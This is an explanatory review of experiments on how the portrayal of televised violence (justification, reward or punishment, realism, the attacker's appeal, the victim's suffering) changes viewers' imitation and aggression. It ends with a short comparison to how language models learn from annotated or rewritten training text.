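# How the portrayal of violence on television affects imitation, and whether the same features matter in AI training text

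## What it means for context to change imitation

Researchers on media violence study whether people who watch violence become more likely to behave violently. US government inquiries into the question date back to at least 1954, according to *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, a review of the field by Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues (2003). Most studies since then concern television and film. Some researchers focus on how a programme shows violence (who commits it, why, and what happens afterwards) more than on how much of it people see.

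Two films might each show a man beating another man unconscious with a pool cue. In the first, the attacker is the hero and his victim murdered his brother. The film cuts away before showing the injuries, and the hero drives home with no police pursuing him. In the second, the attacker wants the victim's wallet. A court sends him to prison, and the film follows the victim through months of learning to walk again. Researchers who study portrayal claim that viewers copy the first beating more readily than the second. The *National Television Violence Study*, a content analysis of American programmes from the mid-1990s, assumed that such differences matter far more than the amount of violence.

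Each of these differences is a contextual feature, a property of how a film or programme shows a violent act rather than of the act itself. The study's researchers listed eight: the perpetrator, the motive, weapons, how extensive or graphic the violence is, realism, reward or punishment, the consequences for the victim, and humour. Imitation means performing an act like one the viewer has observed. A moderator is a factor that changes the size of another factor's effect. Justification, for instance, is a moderator if film violence affects viewers more when it is presented as deserved or morally right ("justified violence") than when it is not.

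The two pool-cue films differ in motive, punishment, visible suffering and the appeal of the attacker, so if one audience copied more than the other, nobody could tell which feature was responsible. A content analysis cannot identify the feature either, because it examines programmes and not their viewers. Researchers need experiments and surveys for that, and the results depend on what they decide to measure.

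### Copying, aggression and approval

A viewer of the revenge film might hit someone with a pool cue. He might shove a colleague, or spread a lie about him, which resembles nothing in the film. Or he might do nothing but come to think that murderers deserve a beating. Studies of media violence often group all of these together.

Only the blow with the cue is imitation. The shove and the lie are aggression in general, which Anderson and colleagues define as any behaviour that a person intends to harm someone else. This includes insults and malicious gossip as well as physical attacks. The opinion about murderers is approval of violence, which is a belief. Anderson and colleagues want behaviour, thoughts and emotions kept separate, and the word "aggression" used only for behaviour.

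One experiment can produce more than one of these effects. In *Social Learning Theory* (1971), Albert Bandura described children who had watched someone pummel a large doll with a mallet. They copied the attack on the doll and also spent more time than other children pounding other things with a mallet. Only the blows to the doll count as imitation, so a researcher who counts every blow measures something broader. Strictly, neither count measures aggression as Anderson and colleagues define it, because a doll is not a person and nobody can harm it.

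The experiments on justified violence have the opposite limitation. In those that Anderson and colleagues review, angry participants became more likely to attack people who had provoked them earlier. The aggression was towards a real person, but it need not have resembled anything on the screen. Age groups are also hard to compare, because researchers often record aggressive behaviour in children and aggressive thoughts in college students. An apparent difference between the groups may come from the different measures.

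Approval of violence can matter even when viewers don't imitate it. In *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, Bandura (2001) took up Ball-Rokeach's 1972 point that few viewers ever have enough reason to use the violence they have seen, but the justifications presented with it can help build public support for a policy.

### The arithmetic of moderation

Suppose researchers run an experiment with four groups. All the numbers here are invented. Two groups watch a film of two men fighting, and the other two watch a film of the same men fishing. Before each film, half the viewers hear that the man who loses in the fight film is a murderer. The other half hear a story about him that includes no murder. Every participant then has a chance to hurt someone who has insulted them, and the researchers score the response from 0 to 10.

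| Story before the film | Fishing film | Fight film | Effect of the violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is a murderer, so the fight looks justified | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| The man has no such past | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The fight raised the score by 4 points with the justification and by 2 points without it. Moderation is the difference between those two differences:

(9 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 2

If the fight had added 4 points in both rows, justification would not have moderated its effect. The fishing film is needed as a control because the murder story has a small effect of its own. Among viewers of the fishing film, those who heard the story scored 5 instead of 4. Subtracting 6 from 9 would therefore attribute 3 extra points to justified violence, even though 1 of them came from the story alone.

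A simpler design drops the fishing film and compares only the two versions of the fight. It yields a score of 9 for the justified fight and 6 for the unjustified one, but it can't show whether either fight raised or lowered aggression. That depends on what viewers would have scored after a neutral film. For simplicity, this example leaves aside the story's own effect and uses one neutral score for everyone. If that score is 4, both versions raised aggression, the justified one by more. If it is 6, the unjustified fight had no effect. If it is 9, the justified fight had no effect and the unjustified one lowered aggression by 3 points. A broadcaster who cut the justification from a film would therefore still be showing something harmful if the neutral score were 4, but something that calms viewers if it were 9.

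*Media Exposure's Impact on Latitude of Moral Sanction for Violent Reprisal* (Lachlan, 2003) cites several experiments in which justified violence made aggression more likely, and 1981 work by Geen which suggests that unjustified violence may reduce it. If two violent films lead to different levels of aggression, only a neutral comparison can show whether one film raised aggression, the other lowered it, or both.

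Moderation is also harder to detect than a plain effect. Testing for it means comparing two differences, so the estimate includes random variation from four groups instead of two, and each group needs about twice as many people for the same precision. A small experiment may be able to show that a violent film has an effect but be far too small to show that justification changes that effect.

Finally, a moderator can shrink an effect without removing it. Anderson and colleagues found no moderator that protected viewers completely. In experiments, cartoon violence still affected college students, even though they know it is unreal.

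### Bandura's four processes

The usual explanation of why context should matter is Bandura's account of observational learning, which is learning by watching others. Earlier theorists had supposed that a person must perform an act and receive a reward for it before he can learn it. Bandura objected that people often reproduce an act days or months after seeing it, having neither practised it nor gained anything by it in the meantime. He divided the process into attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. Copying can fail at any of these steps, so a viewer who does not copy may have missed the act, forgotten it, lacked the means or lacked a reason. (Psychologists call the person observed "the model", a sense of the word that has nothing to do with language models.)

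Attention comes first because a viewer has to notice the essentials of an act to imitate it. People watch those who are attractive or whose methods seem to work, and they ignore others, so an attacker's appeal should matter at this step. Television may make that appeal less important, though, because the screen itself can hold viewers' attention. Bandura reported that children who watched a screen intently in a darkened room later reproduced the same amount of what they had seen whether or not the experimenters had promised them a reward for copying.

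Retention depends on storing the act as images or words. Someone who watches another person walk through a maze will remember the route better as "right, left, right, right, left" than as a series of pictures. In the studies Bandura cites, observers who turned what they saw into words or short labels learned and remembered it better than those who only watched. Few of the eight features directly affect this step, but an adult's comments might. A parent who describes a violent act in order to condemn it could also be helping the child remember it.

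Reproduction requires the skills and physical means to perform the act. Bandura gives the example of a child who has learned how to drive a car by watching but is too short to work the controls. Context probably affects reproduction least. A realistic scene may be easier to copy if the act requires ordinary objects and strength, but the stronger argument that realism matters concerns motivation, because viewers who believe that events on screen resemble life have more reason to expect the same results for themselves.

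Most of the features should act on motivation, which determines whether a person who could copy an act does so. Bandura's 2001 article distinguished three kinds of incentive: what happens to the person himself, what he sees happen to others, and how he judges his own conduct. Reward and punishment on screen are incentives of the second kind. So is humour, if the *National Television Violence Study* was right that a joke makes violence seem rewarding. Justification and the victim's suffering work through self-judgement. People ordinarily hold back from cruelty because they would reproach themselves for it, and a moral reason can remove the reproach or even replace it with pride. Hiding the victim's injuries also weakens the reproach, since viewers see less to feel guilty about. The attacker matters again at this step, because viewers are more encouraged by the successes of people like themselves.

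Weapons and graphic detail fit the scheme less well. The *National Television Violence Study* included weapons because the sight of a gun or knife often brings violent thoughts and memories to mind. Psychologists call this priming, and it can make viewers more aggressive even if they learned nothing from the film. Extensive graphic violence may dull viewers' distress at later violence, which is a different process from both learning and priming.

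### Learning an act and doing it

Bandura's separation of learning from motivation leads to a distinction between acquisition, which is being able to reproduce an observed act, and performance, which is doing it unprompted. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. In his 1965 experiment, summarised on the University of Texas at El Paso (UTEP) page *Albert Bandura*, children who had seen an adult punished for attacking a doll copied the attack less than other children did, but reproduced just as much of it once the experimenters offered treats. Punishment on screen can therefore suppress an act that the viewer has learned. Bandura held that people who see someone punished for a new act learn the act and the restraint together.

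The change in the children's unprompted behaviour is an example of vicarious reinforcement, a change in an observer's behaviour that results from seeing someone else rewarded or punished. Where punishment makes the observer less likely to act, Bandura also calls it vicarious punishment. He called vicarious reinforcement a descriptive term because it doesn't explain how the change happens. Observers may learn from the outcome what others will tolerate, hope for a similar reward, become afraid, or come to think more or less highly of the person rewarded or punished. For acts that people normally disapprove of, Bandura reported that seeing the offender go unpunished encouraged observers as much as seeing him rewarded. The revenge film, which ends without police, could therefore encourage viewers as much as if the avenger had received a medal.

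Punishment does not always lower a character's standing. Bandura also noted that people who risk punishment for their rights or beliefs can win admiration, and an audience might admire a film hero more after he goes calmly to prison for avenging his brother. The effect of punishment may depend on the character's motive. If it does, the results of a study that varies only the punishment would apply only to the motive it used.

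Viewers form beliefs about when aggression is acceptable, as well as expectations about its consequences. Anderson and colleagues describe how children infer such beliefs from repeated observation and learn "scripts", which are sets of rules for interpreting and handling a situation. One script might be to hit someone who insults you. A child who believes that hitting is right has less reason to stop when a teacher is watching than a child who only expects to get away with it, and may apply the belief to quarrels that look nothing like the film.

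### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building one. Developers run the program on a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, and repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers in it to raise the probability it gives to the piece that actually came next. At this stage, they normally train the model to predict the text as written, whether it is a recipe or a threat.

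Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts than the one used in pretraining. For example, developers might use several thousand sample conversations in which an assistant answers ordinary questions and declines dangerous ones. The method of adjusting the model can be the same as in pretraining.

Developers who find harmful material in either set can delete it, or keep it and change its context. Suppose a man boasts in a forum post about beating up a stranger. Annotation, which is like a parent's remarks during a film, leaves the boast in place and adds a label, warning or comment, such as a line above the post that marks it as praise of assault. Rewriting, which is like shooting the scene again, replaces the post with a version that presents the harmful content differently, such as one that describes the same beating and includes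 the stranger's broken jaw.

If developers annotate the boast, training still raises the probability of its original words unless they exclude those words from the adjustment. If they rewrite it, the original wording disappears, but a faithful new version may preserve enough detail for a model to learn how the act was done. Researchers often test a trained model by sending it a set of harmful requests and reporting the attack success rate, the share with which it complies. A low rate does not establish that the model lacks the material, because fine-tuning may have taught it to refuse requests that it could otherwise fulfil.

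## Experiments on reward, punishment and justification

In *Vicarious Reinforcement and Imitative Learning*, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1963) tested whether young children are more likely to copy an attacker who wins than one who is punished. They randomly assigned 40 boys and 40 girls from the Stanford University Nursery School, whose average age was just over four, to four groups. Two groups watched a five-minute television programme in which a man was physically and verbally aggressive in a playroom. One group saw him get the better of another man, while the other saw him severely punished for the same behaviour. A third group saw the two men play energetically but peacefully with the same toys, and a fourth saw no programme.

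Each child then spent 20 minutes in a room with objects they could use to re-enact the attack, including a baton, a lasso, dart guns and inflatable "Bobo" dolls. The room also had quieter toys, such as building blocks and a doll's house. A hidden observer, who did not know which programme the child had watched, scored imitation of the man's acts, such as lassoing the doll, separately from other aggression, such as punching it. Children who had seen the attacker win copied him more than children who had seen him punished, although many of them, especially the girls, copied very little.

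The experimenters also asked each child what he or she thought of the characters. Many disapproved of the winner even though they had copied him. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Breeding Violence on Television* (1968), they called his behaviour objectionable and criticised him openly. Children can therefore imitate someone they disapprove of, and a researcher who had only asked for their opinion of the attacker would have expected them to copy the loser. However, the interview came after the play session. Some children may have condemned the man because an adult was asking, and it is hard to know what they thought of him while they were copying him.

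The experiment could not show whether reward increased imitation, punishment reduced it, or both, because no group saw the attack without a reward or punishment afterward. The two control groups are little help in settling this, since those children had not seen the acts and were unlikely to reproduce them.

### Reward, punishment and no reaction

In Bandura's 1965 experiment, children watched a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll, with one of three endings. Texas Wesleyan University's online textbook describes two of the endings. In the rewarded version, a second adult called the attacker "a strong champion" and gave him sweets and soft drinks. In the punished version, the second adult called him a "big bully" and spanked him with a rolled-up magazine. In the third version, nobody reacted. The experimenters then left each child alone with a doll, without instructions.

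A psychology textbook from Macmillan and the summary by UTEP both report that the punished group copied less than the rewarded and no-reaction groups. Neither indicates that praise and sweets raised imitation above the level that followed no reaction. This agrees with Bandura's later statement that seeing an offender go unpunished encourages observers as much as seeing him rewarded. Some descriptions, including the Texas Wesleyan textbook's, compare only the rewarded and punished groups, so readers could easily credit the reward with a difference that the punishment produced.

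A reward may add little because, as Galanaki and Malafantis (2022) point out in *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, a child who sees an adult's attack go unpunished gets the message that aggression is acceptable. A four-year-old who hits things at home usually expects somebody to object, so watching a man hit a doll without anyone objecting already teaches the child most of what the sweets could have added. The no-reaction film is therefore a poor baseline for measuring the effect of consequences. A broadcaster who cut a villain's rewards without adding any punishment would also have little reason to expect less copying.

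In 1964, Walters and Parke found a similar pattern in children's willingness to break rules, which is held back by the same kind of restraint as aggression. Their films showed someone misbehaving and then being rewarded, being punished or getting no reaction, while another group of children saw no film. Children who saw the reward gave in to temptation more readily than the no-film group, and so did children who saw the punishment. To explain the effect of punishment, Walters and Parke suggested that consequences on screen signal what is permitted in a given setting, drawing on the results from the children who saw no reaction.

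If that result holds for violence, a punished ending is better than an unpunished one but may still be worse than not showing the act. Testing this requires a comparison with the no-film group, which serves the same purpose as the fishing film in the earlier example.

### The incentive test

After the free play in the 1965 experiment, the researchers asked every child to show what the adult in the film had done, and gave a treat or sticker for each act reproduced. The difference between the groups disappeared.

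This is the main evidence for separating acquisition from performance, and the order of the two tests makes it a little stronger. Children in the rewarded and no-reaction groups had already practised the attack more during free play, which should have given them an advantage when the children were offered treats, but the punished group matched them. Because virtually all the children could reproduce what they had seen, the test shows that the punished group had learned the acts, but it could easily have missed a small difference in how well they had learned them. A longer or more complicated attack might have revealed such a difference.

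Offering treats motivated the children and also showed them that the adults in the room now wanted to see the attack, which removed any warning the punishment had given. For television, this matters most when a viewer's circumstances differ from the villain's. The Harvard Crimson complained in 1968 that programmes let criminals prosper until the last commercial and then punished them, on the assumption that the ending would cancel what viewers had learned. Bandura's results suggest that a viewer who thinks he will not be caught still knows how the crime was done.

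### Changing the story and keeping the film

Research on justification mostly used older participants and a different method. A confederate (an assistant posing as another participant) insulted the real participant or gave him electric shocks. The participant then watched a short film, usually of a prize fight, and afterwards could punish the confederate. In at least five of these experiments, all the participants saw the same beating. The researchers changed only the story they told in a few sentences before the film, so any difference in behaviour came from this annotation.

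Berkowitz and Rawlings published an early experiment on justification in 1963. According to Lachlan's summary, provoked viewers of justified violence showed more aggressive attitudes towards other people. In 1967 Berkowitz and Geen measured behaviour. Participants angered by a confederate gave him stronger shocks if they had been told that the boxer they saw beaten deserved it than if they had been told that the boxer did not. In 1970 Hoyt compared two possible justifications for the same beating. Angry participants were more aggressive when it was described as revenge than when it was described as self-defence.

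Hoyt's result does not fit well with the idea that viewers respond to how morally acceptable the violence is. Most people would consider self-defence a better reason than revenge for hitting someone, so if the idea were right, self-defence should have produced more aggression. But a confederate had just provoked the participants, so revenge was closer to what they wanted, and they may have responded to that similarity.

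*Reactions of Juvenile Delinquents to “Justified” and “Less Justified” Movie Violence* (1974) reported a similar result outside universities, among delinquents living in institutions. The researchers insulted some of them before the film and described the losing boxer either as a man who callously exploited others or as a more sympathetic person. Among the insulted delinquents, those who saw the exploiter beaten gave stronger shocks than a control group who saw no film. They also gave stronger shocks than those who saw the sympathetic man beaten, though this difference was modest. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of justification. The first could partly reflect the excitement of watching any fast-moving film, because the control group saw none.

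### A fight with four introductions

Geen and Stonner (1972), in *The context of observed violence*, report the most detailed figures, from a study of 80 male psychology students. The confederate gave each student either 2 or 10 electric shocks, supposedly to show how far he agreed with the student's opinions. The men who received 10 shocks averaged 51.6 on a 100-point anger scale, and those who received 2 averaged 34.8. All the men then watched the same six-minute scene from the film *Champion*, in which a boxer named Dunne savagely beats another named Kelly.

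Before the scene, the experimenter read out one of four stories. Afterwards the student had to "teach" the confederate some facts about the film and give him a shock for each mistake, choosing a strength from 1 to 10. The confederate made 15 mistakes, all planned in advance. These are the average strengths that the students chose:

| Story told before the scene | Men who had received 10 shocks | Men who had received 2 shocks |
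|---|---|---|
| Dunne is avenging an earlier beating by Kelly | 6.29 | 4.72 |
| Kelly wants revenge, and wins later in the film | 6.63 | 4.87 |
| Both men are professionals with no grudge | 5.16 | 6.82 |
| Kelly wants revenge and fails | 4.94 | 4.91 |

The effect of the stories depended on whether the confederate had attacked the viewer. Compared with the professional fight, Dunne's revenge raised the average by 1.13 points among the men who had received 10 shocks and lowered it by 2.10 among the rest. Neither the stories nor the attack had a significant effect overall, so averaging over the two groups of men would have hidden the effect of the stories.

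The increase of 1.13 was too small to be statistically significant by itself, with only about ten men in each group. Geen and Stonner had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, published in 1973, in which angry men were more aggressive after revenge than after a professional fight, while calm men showed the reverse. In the second experiment, angry men gave significantly stronger shocks after either story of successful revenge than after the story in which revenge failed.

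The two stories about Kelly also test the effect of reward. In both, he wants revenge for the same reason and takes the same beating on screen. The stories differ only in the outcome, which the students didn't see. In one version, they were told that he would win later. Hearing this raised the score by 1.69 points among the angry men (6.63 against 4.94) and made almost no difference among the others. A good reason for violence may encourage an angry viewer only if the violence seems to work.

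Geen and Stonner concluded that the stories changed how much viewers restrained themselves. Students in all the groups found the film about equally violent and exciting, which ruled out some other explanations. The students' answers about restraint supported the conclusion less consistently. Angry men who had seen Dunne's easy revenge reported holding back less than the other angry men. Those who expected Kelly to win reported as much restraint as those who expected him to fail, yet they gave stronger shocks. Geen and Stonner suggested that these men had learned from Kelly's beating that revenge is possible but painful. People may also be poor judges of how much they held back a few minutes earlier.

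The experiment had no neutral film, so it can't show whether successful revenge raised the angry men's aggression or failed revenge lowered it. Geen's 1981 work suggests that watching unjustified violence can lower aggression. This may be because aggression that looks unjustified arouses feelings incompatible with being aggressive, an explanation that Berkowitz and Rawlings proposed in 1963 and Mueller (1976) describes. For example, a viewer who feels sorry for the victim may be less inclined to hurt anyone. Among the experiments described here, there is less evidence for this reduction than for the finding that angry viewers act more aggressively after justified violence than after unjustified violence.

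### Angry participants and mild attacks

These results rely on angry participants, which limits how far they apply to ordinary viewing. Someone who watches a revenge film after a quarrel resembles the men who received 10 shocks, but most viewers on any evening probably do not. In both of Geen and Stonner's experiments, revenge made calm men less aggressive than a professional fight did. Geen and Stonner suggested that calm participants gave shocks mainly to please the experimenter, so a boxer who hit people because it was his job was a better example for them. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, although Hoyt's comparison of revenge and self-defence also fits it. The young children in Bandura's doll studies may not have been calm either. Galanaki and Malafantis describe how the experimenters let the children play with attractive toys and then took the toys away to provoke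 them before the test.

A common objection to all this research is that hitting a doll or giving someone a mild shock is not violence. Galanaki and Malafantis argue that the new attacks the children invented on the doll suggest they were playing. The shocks hurt a little, but an experimenter had told the participants to give them as part of a task. Anderson and colleagues reply that ethics rules out experiments on serious violence, and that people who score high on mild laboratory aggression also tend to be more violent in real life. This is a reasonable argument for using the shock machine to tell aggressive people from peaceful ones, but it does not show that a film which raises someone's shock setting by a point for a few minutes also makes them more likely to assault somebody. The doll studies are better evidence about imitation, which the shock studies did not measure.

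### What counts as justified

Researchers have used the word "justified" for several different things. Lachlan compared their definitions in his 2003 dissertation, which covers two further experiments, by Meyer (1972) and by Berkowitz and Powers (1979):

| Experiment | What made the violence justified |
|---|---|
| Berkowitz and Rawlings, 1963 | The victim was a disliked villain |
| Berkowitz and Geen, 1967 | The victim was a scoundrel who deserved a beating |
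| Hoyt, 1970 | The attacker was answering an earlier attack or a credible threat |
| Meyer, 1972 | The victim was disliked and had done something that called for retaliation |
| Geen and Stonner, 1973 | The attacker was answering an earlier attack |
| Berkowitz and Powers, 1979 | The victim was disliked and had done wrong |
| Geen, 1981 | The victim was an immoral scoundrel |

The definition of unjustified violence also varied. In some experiments it meant violence without a clear reason, in others violence out of greed, and for Berkowitz and Powers it meant enjoying the sight of someone suffering.

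Lachlan objected that these definitions mix the attacker's motive, the provocation he faced and how much viewers like the characters. If a likeable man hits a scoundrel who struck him first, and viewers become more aggressive, any of the three might be the cause. Viewers might copy a likeable man even when his reasons are bad. Lachlan thought this was a practical problem, because villains on television often have a grievance and heroes sometimes do not.

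Lachlan drew on an idea from social psychology, that people feel uncomfortable when someone they like does something they consider wrong. They can remove the discomfort by liking the person less or by deciding that the act was not so bad. A viewer who excuses a hero's bad behaviour in this second way becomes more tolerant of violence. According to Lachlan, the older experiments could not have detected this effect, because in all of them the justified attackers were likeable and the unjustified ones were not.

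The last claim is too strong. By his own account, several of the experiments changed viewers' opinion of the victim, and viewers could think the beating was deserved without liking the attacker. The stories in Geen and Stonner's 1972 experiment presented neither boxer as good or bad, although students may have felt for the one who had lost before. The comparison between Kelly's success and his failure avoids the problem almost completely, since the man, his motive and the provocation stay the same, but it tests consequences rather than justification. The objection holds for justification, and it is strongest where the story made the victim a scoundrel, because a viewer who despises the victim may enjoy the beating without thinking about whether it was right.

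Lachlan then separated the attacker's motive from how much viewers liked the attacker, in an experiment with 225 students. He combined a liked, disliked or neutral attacker with an acceptable, unacceptable or unknown motive, for nine versions with about 25 students each. Afterwards he measured how acceptable the students found the violence in the film, and how violent a reprisal they would accept in a written story.

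Violence by liked characters encouraged hostile responses whatever the motive. Lachlan was most concerned about liked characters with unacceptable motives, who seemed especially likely to encourage attitudes that favour aggression. Students were also surprisingly tolerant of violence when they knew nothing about the attacker or his reasons. These findings suggest that likeability explains some of the effect that earlier researchers attributed to justification. But they concern approval, and the students had no chance to hurt anyone. Behaviour may not follow the same pattern, since the Stanford children who condemned the winner copied him anyway.

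### Brain responses to justified violence

Adebimpe, Bassett and colleagues (2019), in *Intersubject Synchronization of Late Adolescent Brain Responses to Violent Movies*, tested whether viewers' brains respond differently to justified and unjustified violence. They scanned the brains of 26 regular viewers of violent films, whose average age was 20. Each person watched four justified and four unjustified scenes of gun violence from popular films, and each scene followed a clip of the same characters talking. A separate panel of 610 adults had rated the violence on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the justified scenes an average of 3.82 and the unjustified scenes 2.67.

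The researchers measured whether activity in a given brain region rose and fell at the same moments in different viewers, rather than how active the region was. They did this by correlating each person's signal with the average of everyone else's. During justified shootings, activity was more synchronized across viewers in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain that often responds to rewarding events. During unjustified shootings, it was more synchronized in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which is further to the side and tends to respond to unpleasant events. Adebimpe and colleagues interpreted the two patterns as acceptance and disapproval. Consistent with this, viewers reported feeling better about the justified shooters (2.67 on a four-point scale) than the unjustified ones (2.27).

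The justified and unjustified scenes came from different films, with different actors and events, so the experiment controlled its material less closely than the boxing studies did. The researchers removed blood and suffering from the more graphic scenes to make the two sets more alike, but remaining differences in pace or plot might also have synchronised viewers' brain activity. The participants regularly watched violent films, so it is hard to know whether other people would respond in the same way. Activity in the region linked with reward was also more synchronised across viewers during the unjustified shootings than during the conversations before them, which Adebimpe and colleagues thought might reflect some liking for unjustified violence too.

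Even if their interpretation is correct, it concerns how people judge violence while they watch it. The researchers did not provoke participants or give them an opportunity to be aggressive afterwards, and they left it to future work to test whether such responses lead people to imitate what they saw or to use a weapon in self-defence.

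## Experiments on realism, the perpetrator and the victim's suffering

In 1972, the US Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee reported in *Television and Growing Up* that social scientists could not yet say which contextual features had a major effect. Researchers have since tested realism several times. They have studied the attacker's appeal less, and the few experiments on the victim's suffering have had conflicting results.

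### A riot from the news or from Hollywood

Seymour Feshbach, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, first tried to study realism by showing some children newsreel footage of war and others a war drama. The results were ambiguous, partly because the films differed in many ways besides being real or fictional, so in a second experiment he used a single film and changed only what he told the children about it. He published this second experiment in 1972, and his account of it appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Media Violence* (1985), the record of a hearing on television and children.

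The six-minute film showed police with clubs attacking student demonstrators. Feshbach told one group of children that news photographers had filmed the riot on the spot, and another that a Hollywood studio had made the film and that they might recognise some of the actors. Both descriptions were plausible because he had spliced together footage of a real campus riot and a television story about one. A third group saw no film. Each child then played a guessing game with an experimenter and, whenever the experimenter made a mistake, chose how loud a noise to play him. The experimenter said the loudest noise was so painful that he did not want to demonstrate it.

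Across 13 mistakes, the average setting was 4.30 among children who thought the riot was real, 3.40 among those who had seen no film and 2.29 among those who thought the riot was fictional. All three differences were statistically significant. The gap between the two film groups appeared in both boys and girls, and in every age group and social class that Feshbach tested.

Feshbach's no-film group provides a baseline that most of the boxing experiments lacked. Compared with that group, the "real" riot raised the setting by 0.90 and the "fictional" riot lowered it by 1.11. However, he did not include a peaceful film introduced in the same two ways. Children who expect a newsreel may be more tense than children who expect a story, whatever the film contains, and he could not separate this effect from that of believing the violence was real.

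The kind of violence shown may also have mattered. Feshbach thought that news teaches children how people behave and which behaviour society approves of. A child who believes that the police really charged the students has learned that people in authority use force. This is close to presenting the violence as justified, so a newsreel of a mugging might not have had the same effect. Like the shock studies, Feshbach's experiment did not measure imitation.

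Later experiments produced a similar difference between real and fictional violence. In 1973 Berkowitz and Alioto found that angry men were more aggressive after a war film if they thought it was a documentary than if they thought it was a Hollywood production. Geen reported in 1975 that violence presented as real led to more aggression and physical arousal than violence presented as fictional. In *Violence on American Television*, Hwang (2001) also cites experiments by Thomas and Tell (1974) and Atkin (1983) as evidence that realism increases the risk. Atkin showed children a fight presented either as news or as part of a film advertisement, and the news version led to more aggression.

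Feshbach's other finding, that fictional violence makes children less aggressive than no violence at all, has much less support. He suggested that a fantasy might give an angry child a harmless way to express his feelings, put him in a better mood, or make him stop and think before acting. He considered it unlikely that watching someone hurt a fictional villain would reduce the wish to hurt a real person, and he acknowledged that the other explanations needed testing. His experiment did not test any of them.

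### Cartoons and children too young for the label

Knowing that violence is fictional does not seem to be enough to make it harmless. In another 1963 experiment, Bandura, Ross and Ross found that a cartoon attack on a Bobo doll increased nursery-school children's aggression at least as much as more realistic versions. Some children watched an adult attack the doll in the same room, some watched a film of an adult doing so, and some watched a film of an actor dressed as a cartoon cat. Their average scores for aggressive acts of all kinds were 83 after the live attack, 92 after the ordinary film and 99 after the cartoon, compared with 54 for children who had seen no attack.

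Friedrich and Stein (1973) studied the effect outside the laboratory by showing preschool children Batman and Superman cartoons, educational programmes or neutral films at nursery school over several weeks. Among children who were already fairly aggressive, those who watched the superhero cartoons behaved more aggressively towards others afterwards than those who watched the other programmes. Anderson and colleagues found the effect in college students too, so it does not depend on mistaking a cartoon for real life.

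Age may explain part of the conflict with Feshbach's result. He expected his labels to make little difference to preschool children, who do not yet distinguish clearly between fantasy and reality. A child needs some idea of what an actor is before "a Hollywood studio made this" can change how he sees a fight. But if preschool children treated everything on screen as real, a cartoon and an ordinary film would be equally realistic to them, and comparing the two would not test realism. Neither result settles the other, because Bandura, Ross and Ross changed how lifelike the attacker looked, while Feshbach changed whether children believed that an event had happened.

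Whether a child can carry out the act may matter most for imitation. The cat attacked a doll, and the children later had the same kind of doll to attack. Mary Ann Banta, a nursery teacher who testified at the 1984 Senate hearing, described three- to five-year-olds who tried to climb walls like Spider-Man and aimed a particular kick that she traced to the series *Kung Fu*. Spider-Man is not realistic, but a child can still try to climb a wall. After *The Dukes of Hazzard*, whose characters drive recklessly, the children stopped building roads for their toy cars and sent the cars flying through the air instead. Banta's account is only an anecdote, since she had no comparable class that did not watch these programmes. She also noted that children who had seen a programme soon taught the games to those who had not, so some imitators may have been copying their classmates.

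Feshbach suggested that a detailed depiction of a violent act works more as instructions than as a story. If he is right, a broadcaster could make a fight obviously fictional and still teach viewers how to carry out the violence. Comparing the labels in his experiment could not test this, because both groups saw the same amount of detail.

### Liking the attacker and imagining being him

Viewers can like a character without wanting to be him, and they can imagine a scene from the point of view of a character they dislike. Researchers call taking a character's point of view "identification", although some use the word for wanting to resemble a character, which is closer to admiration. The distinction affects what a broadcaster should change. Making a violent hero less likeable would reduce copying that depends on liking him, but it might do little if the camera still showed every fight from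 his point of view.

Good qualities make characters more likeable. Hwang describes a 1977 experiment in which Zillmann and Cantor showed children a short film with a kind, a malicious or a neutral main character. The children liked the kind one much more than the malicious one. In Hoffner's 1996 study, 7- to 12-year-olds were more likely to want to be like characters who were kind and helpful. Whether a character used violence made no difference to how much they wanted to be like that character. Violent heroes can therefore be role models, but neither result shows that children copy the violence of characters they like.

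In 1983 Liss, Reinhardt and Fredriksen came closer to testing this. Children were more aggressive immediately after watching a violent cartoon about superheroes than after watching a violent cartoon without them. This fits the idea that an attractive attacker increases the effect, but superheroes are also powerful, usually win and normally fight for a good cause, so the result could equally be due to reward or justification. Hwang also cites a 1995 study that compared children who had watched an episode of *Power Rangers*, a series about teenagers who fight monsters, with children who had not. That comparison can test whether the programme increased aggression, but not how much of the increase was due to the heroes' appeal.

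Leyens and Picus (1973) manipulated identification more directly. They asked some of the men who watched a violent film to imagine themselves as the protagonist, and these men were more aggressive afterwards than the others. Everyone saw the same film, so a more likeable hero cannot explain the difference. But a man who imagines throwing each punch is also rehearsing an attack, and the instruction may have suggested to him that the experimenters wanted aggression. Ordinary viewers receive no such instruction, and it is hard to know how often they deliberately imagine themselves as the attacker.

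Children may copy people who have power even if they don't like them. In another experiment from 1963, Bandura, Ross and Ross found that children copied an adult who controlled a supply of attractive toys more than they copied an adult who received them. The adults were in the room and most of what they did was harmless, so this is evidence about imitation but not about violent films. The winner the Stanford children watched had also gained control of the toys, which may explain why they copied him despite disapproving of him.

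The evidence on similarity between viewer and perpetrator is no clearer. In Bandura's first doll experiment, published in 1961, boys copied a man's physical attack more than a woman's, which fits the idea that children prefer to copy people like themselves. But girls also copied physical attacks slightly more when the attacker was a man. Children of both sexes may have thought that hitting was something men do. Anderson and colleagues conclude that identification and an attractive perpetrator can influence the effect of media violence, but that the results are inconsistent. Researchers can use surveys to follow a viewer's attachment to characters for years, but in an experiment they have to create it within minutes.

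### Showing what happens to the victim

Gordon (1973), in *The Effect of Viewing Physical Consequences of Violence on Perceptions and Aggressiveness*, uses the term "aggression anxiety" for the anxiety about committing aggressive acts that should hold viewers back after they see a victim suffer. An adult who asks children to think about the victim is trying to produce much the same feeling.

Gordon describes two earlier experiments summarised in a research review by Goranson. In one, an unpublished study by Tannenbaum and Goranson, angry participants watched a prize fight and then heard a recorded account of the aftermath. One version described suffering and death, another described success and fame, and a neutral one went back over the fight. Participants punished others less after hearing about the death than after hearing either of the other versions. Because the neutral version was also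 followed by more punishment, the difference was not due only to fame encouraging aggression. The recording was an annotation, since it came after the film and described the harm without showing any more of it.

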